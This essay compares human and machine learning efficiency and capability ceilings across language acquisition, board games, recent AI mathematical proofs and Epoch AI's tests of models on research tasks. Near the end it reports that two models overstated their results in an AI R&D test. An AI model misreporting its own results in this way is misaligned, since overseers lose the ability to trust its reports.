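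### The words a child hears

People's most impressive learning may be in language. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and no more than about 40 million by age three. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives a figure of about 100 million words by age 13, compared with roughly 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, for the AI model Llama 3. At 1.3 tokens per word, Llama 3 was trained on over 100,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard.

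Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, reviewed the results of the contest and of similar studies. The usual test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and a model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The table also includes a result from *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) for Pythia-410m, a small model trained on an ordinary, much larger collection of text.

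| Learner | Words of training text | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, winner of the 2024 contest | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Pythia-410m | About 230 billion | 80.5% |
| Individual adults | Perhaps 350 million by college age | About 90% |

The small models do much worse on the constructions that linguists find most interesting. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. Children learn this, and by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words, their grammar resembles an adult's. Models trained on 10 to 50 million words hardly beat chance at forming questions. Training them on speech addressed to children instead of Wikipedia did not consistently improve or worsen their grammar.

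One explanation, associated with Noam Chomsky, is that children are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. In Solomonoff's terms, human grammars would be short programs on a child's reference machine. Bazin and colleagues think the BabyLM results neither prove nor disprove this. Frank suggests another possibility, that children learn more efficiently from words as they hear more of them, while models get the same proportional return throughout.

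Children also see what people are talking about and get answers when they speak, so *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that comparing word counts can mislead. But blind children learn to speak well too. And *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that contest entries that learned from pictures as well as text have not beaten the organizers' baseline models.

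Children may also make up for scarce data with more computation. Training the smallest version of GPT-2 on 100 million words, with ten passes through the text, takes about 10¹⁸ operations. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a child's brain performs more than 100,000 times that number in its first five years, though only some of them are used for language.

None of this shows that people are near the optimum, because large language models are an easy standard to beat. GPT-BERT matched Pythia-410m on BLiMP after training on 23,000 times fewer words. It was trained on the same text several times and could use the words on both sides of a gap, but it is still a small network with nothing like a child's abilities. Since machines can differ this much in efficiency on the same test, a child's lead over the less efficient ones doesn't show how far a learner could surpass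 a child.

A rough calculation for language learning shows how wide the uncertainty is. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an adult has stored about 12.5 million bits of knowledge about English, mostly about what words mean. A letter or space can carry at most 4.75 bits, so an average word carries at most about 27. A learner that started with no knowledge and had only text would therefore need at least half a million words. By college age, people have encountered roughly 700 times that many. The true minimum must be higher, because much of the information in a sentence is about its subject rather than the language, but nobody knows how much higher. People could be only a few times less efficient than the best possible language learner, or a hundred times less efficient.

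## How far machines have passed people in games, mathematics and research

Nobody knows how little text the best possible language learner would need, but programmers have worked out the best possible result for some board games. The simplest of these is noughts and crosses, in which two careful players always draw. Many children learn how to force a draw by about the age of eight. No machine could do better against them, so people have no room to improve at this game.

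Checkers also ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved this in 2007, after 18 years of work. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to examine one by one. The team calculated the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, some 39 trillion. Then they searched forward from the start of the game until every line of play needed for the proof reached a position whose result they already knew.

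A perfect checkers player therefore never has to lose, and Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician, came close to that. He lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995. Two of those losses were to Schaeffer's program Chinook, in a 1992 match that Tinsley won with four wins and 33 draws. His record slightly overstates how well he played, because human opponents must have missed some of his mistakes. Even so, he got very near the ceiling unaided, in a game with far more positions than anyone could memorize.

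Two players who never lose can still differ in skill, because one may beat weaker opponents more often. The 2007 proof doesn't show how to set traps.

### Chess and Go

In chess, the best programs are well ahead of the best people. If one player's Elo rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Public rating lists put the best engines at roughly 3,600, and the best human players are at about 2,850. With a *D* of 750, *E* is 0.987, so the engine should score about 99 points in 100 games. The figure is rough, because engines earn their ratings against other engines and few serious games connect the two scales.

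The novelist Hugh Howey argues in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?* that chess engine ratings are evidence of a limit on intelligence. He notes that engines quickly surpassed people and then slowed down "somewhere over 3,500", and he expects machines in general to reach a limit at some multiple of the human level. Chess does have a ceiling, but ratings would flatten near perfect play even if engines kept improving quickly, because more games would end in draws.

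Suppose that chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, and that a perfect player beats a certain engine in a fraction *q* of games and draws the rest. The perfect player then scores (1 + *q*)/2 per game, which corresponds to a rating lead of

*D* = 400 × log₁₀((1 + *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*))

If *q* is one in ten, the engine is only 35 points below perfect play. If its programmers reduce *q* to one in 500, it loses fifty times less often but gains just 34 points. To avoid this problem, engine testers often start games from openings that already favour one side, since strong engines would otherwise draw most of their games. This makes the differences between engines larger again.

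Games at odds, in which the stronger player starts with a handicap, avoid the problem in another way. In 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and won 2½–1½. It took a different small handicap in each game, such as starting without a pawn or giving Nakamura several free moves. In 2020 Komodo played the grandmaster David Smerdon without a knight and lost 5–1. A few years later, versions of the engine Leela trained for such games were regularly beating grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight.

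A player who starts a knight down should lose to perfect play, so engines such as Leela win from that position by choosing moves that people tend to answer badly. Their success shows that engines were still getting better at beating people after their ratings in ordinary games had begun to level off, and that the ceiling on their performance depends on the opponent.

Human play in the board game Go was further from the ceiling than people had realized. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1. Its successor AlphaGo Zero then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. But a program can be far better than people and still have serious weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by surrounding its stones in a ring, a danger human professionals would have seen easily.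 Researchers had discovered the tactic by training another program to find flaws.

Checkers, chess and Go test similar human abilities, yet Tinsley played checkers almost perfectly, while the best Go players did not come as close to perfect play. So whether people are near the ceiling or far from it depends on how difficult the task is.

### What more computing buys

A common rule of thumb is that doubling a chess engine's computing power adds 50 to 70 Elo points in fast games, and less when the engine already has plenty of time. At 60 points per doubling, engines' 750-point lead over the best people equals 12.5 doublings, so an engine could match the champion with about 1/6,000 of its computing power. The rule probably fails over such a long range, since each doubling matters more to an engine that has little time, but ordinary phones run programs that beat champions.

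Whether these returns are poor depends on the measure, as Ord's point about ratings suggests. They look poor in rating points, because each gain of 60 points takes twice as much computing as the last. But 60 points multiply the odds of winning by 10^(60/400), or 1.41, so the odds grow roughly as the square root of the engine's computing, which is much less discouraging.

In 2021, Andy Jones measured how programs improved, up to perfect play, at Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained programs on boards from 3 to 9 cells wide. Ten times as much computing added about 500 points, so doubling it added about 150. The gains continued at that rate until the programs approached perfect play, and then they stopped. No one could have told from the steady gains alone how far the programs were from perfect play.

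Genewein and colleagues don't know which pattern to expect for abilities outside games. If each equal gain in ability takes several times more effective compute than the last, progress will be slow even though effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it will grow exponentially too. They also calculate that if the cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion now will cost about $250,000 in six years. That would raise the practical ceiling, which depends partly on what people can afford.

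### Three results in mathematics

In mathematics, machines have recently solved problems that people had been unable to solve. The table covers three results from October and November 2026.

| Problem | How long it was open | System | Known human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | 24 years | An unreleased OpenAI model | Unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis | 167 years | Claude | One mathematician chose the approach and guided the early work |
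| Minimum spanning trees in linear time | Decades | GPT-6.2 Astra | Three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result |

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, when he was a doctoral student. The problem can be pictured as a map of towns and roads on which each town needs one of *k* colours. Every road has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because choosing a colour for one town determines all the others and there are only *k* choices to try. But if even a few rules have to fail, this method leads to contradictions. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is at least as hard as any problem in NP to tell a map on which 99 per cent of the rules can hold from one on which at most 1 per cent can.

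OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October, along with hundreds of other manuscripts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 major results among them. The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years. Such proofs need a code, a way of writing a solution with enough redundancy that reading a few symbols exposes most false ones. Moshkovitz found that the model had invented a bizarre new code, unlike those specialists had been using. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI system to read it.

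Some results in the release were less secure. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of it, repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean version could have problems. *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and corrected 14 more.

People were not far behind on this problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September. After seven years of work in the area, he and two doctoral students had recently proved a weaker statement related to the conjecture. They posted a 95-page draft on 14 September, and OpenAI's release in October included a stronger result of the same kind.

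The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the prime numbers. It implies that the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by less than √*x* × ln *x* ÷ (8π), for every *x* above 2,657. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, so the estimate would be wrong by at most 1.1 million. AI systems have made partial progress on the hypothesis. In August, when someone asked Claude to prove it, Claude failed but found a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis describes. Anthropic had two of its own mathematicians check the work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. Human experts had managed to explain that proof by October.

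Levent Alpöge, one of the mathematicians who had checked the August result, announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of how he and Claude found it. Their method descends from one that Stepanov used on a simpler problem, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov limited how many points an equation has by constructing a polynomial that equals zero *M* times over at each point. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most *d*/*M* points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero several times over, because testing for it would mean something like differentiating them.

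Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding place in the real problem. From then on, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. Among other things, it suggested imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, about √*X* of them for primes up to *X*. Alpöge's timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November, but Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes him as saying he had planned since his student days to attack the problem one day and had tried to learn every tool that might help.

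The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. It confirmed that the final theorem is the real Riemann hypothesis and reported that several independently written programs accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) found that all 175,187 parts compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. But a person can't learn much by reading the proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). At 300 pages a day, that would take more than two years to read.

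A human proof may still follow. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI, but Mowshowitz reports that Masullo says it is far from ready and still has problems. If the proof works, it will show that people could solve this problem too and that the machine only solved it earlier.

The third problem is more practical. Suppose a company wants to connect many towns with the cheapest network of cables. The classic method sorts all the possible links by cost, then adds them in that order, skipping any that would close a loop. Because of the sorting, the running time grows slightly faster than the number of links. Researchers wanted a method that avoided this extra time without making random choices. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one. Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes their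 statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

The amount of computing behind these results is the least certain part. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge works at Anthropic and hasn't disclosed how much of the company's computing he used. OpenAI credits its October manuscripts to an internal model, so it is unclear how much computing each one took or how many other problems the model failed to solve. The spanning-tree method probably took the least computing, since GPT-6.2 Astra is available to the public.

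### What people had already achieved

Two of these results also show that people had already reached a ceiling without being able to prove it. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a method for dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. It guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the largest possible number of such links. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, no method that runs in polynomial time can guarantee more. Moshkovitz also mentions a direct proof of this limit in OpenAI's paper. So if P ≠ NP, the 1995 method already had the best guarantee that any polynomial-time method can have.

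By 2000 Bernard Chazelle had a method for the spanning-tree problem that takes time proportional to the number of links, times a very slowly growing factor that is no more than about four for any network that could exist. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published another method and proved that it was as fast as any possible method, up to a constant factor, but they couldn't determine how fast that was. The new result implies that their method also runs in time proportional to the number of links. People had therefore had a method this fast for 24 years without being able to prove it.

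There can thus be little headroom in finding good methods but a lot in proving theorems about them. An engineer who lays cables gains almost nothing from the new algorithm, but the machine did something that specialists had failed to do for decades.

### Better reasoning or more search

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) treats the proof as clear evidence that AI has overtaken people. Yates compares it to "Move 37", an unexpected move that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. A critic could reply that a computer with a proof checker only has to generate attempts until one passes.

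The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, far too long to find by blind trial and error. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of only 1,000 characters. A system that finds such a proof has to be very good at guessing which steps are worth trying, and that is a large part of what mathematicians mean by insight.

But a machine can still make up for weaker guesses with more of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability

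1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a mathematician has one chance in 100 of solving a problem with each serious attempt, and can make ten attempts in a career. The overall chance of success is just under 10 per cent. A machine with one chance in 1,000 is ten times less likely to succeed at each attempt, but if it makes 3,000 attempts, its overall chance is 95 per cent. More attempts help only where a success is easy to recognize, as it is in mathematics when Lean can check the proof.

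The known facts fit a mixture of the two. The new code in the Unique Games proof and the chain of theta lifts look like ideas, and specialists in the field had not thought of them. The length of the Riemann proof suggests a lot of labour that a better reasoner might have avoided, and Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the proof enormously. Some other results depend less on theory. Noahpinion mentions an AI model that disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about polynomials. A single counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, and a person can check it with algebra, however the machine found it.

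A company can also make its system look stronger than it is by trying a thousand problems and announcing only the ones it solves. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that this concern doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance more often than any other result as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. That is a good reply for the Riemann hypothesis, but the share of hard problems that a model can solve remains unknown. An experimenter could measure it by giving models and mathematicians the same new problems and counting how many each solves at the first attempt, then with unlimited attempts.

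The difference doesn't matter to the question of whether people are at the ceiling of capability. A proof is valid however its author found it, and people had not found one. Neither case refutes Chollet's claim about learning efficiency, since the models, like AlphaGo Zero, learned from far more examples than any person could. But if most of the advantage is search, the results support Bostrom's entries on speed and copying more than those on the quality of thought.

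### Where models still trail people

Ability in mathematics may also be a poor guide to ability in other areas. Williams (2026) suggests in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. AI could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

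Tests by the research group Epoch AI give this some support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the spanning-tree algorithm, averaged 65 per cent of that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check their work would not have helped much.

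Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested invention. It asked two models to devise a way of training AI systems as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The score was the share of the human method's improvement that a model achieved:

(model's result − starting result) ÷ (human result − starting result)

If the human method had raised a test score from 50 to 70, a model that reached 53 would get 15 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol got 15 per cent and Claude Fable 5 got 2 per cent, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method.

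As with the early ARC-AGI scores, such failures don't show how high the ceiling is. It must be at least as high as the best result anyone or anything has achieved. If people score 100 and a machine scores 15, the ceiling is still at least 100, and it could be 101 or 10,000. If the machine scores 150 under fair conditions, the ceiling is at least 150, so people had not reached it. One clear success is enough to refute a ceiling at the human level for that task, though not for any other, and it gives only a lower limit on how much further a system could go.

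A persistent shortfall would mean more if many different systems stopped improving just at the human level, as may yet happen in forecasting. That has not happened in Epoch's research tests, where models still do worse than people but newer models do better than older ones. It is also hard to tell which shortfalls will last. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz adds that in July 2026 forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof in the 2040s. Claude also did badly when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, answering 0.05 per cent and calling anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated.

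The design of a test can also hide how far a model has surpassed people. Epoch's November grades compare each result with the work of a good employee, so full marks show only that the model met that standard. A report much better than any employee could write might get the same grade. In the October test, by contrast, a model that invented a better training method than the human one would have scored above 100 per cent.
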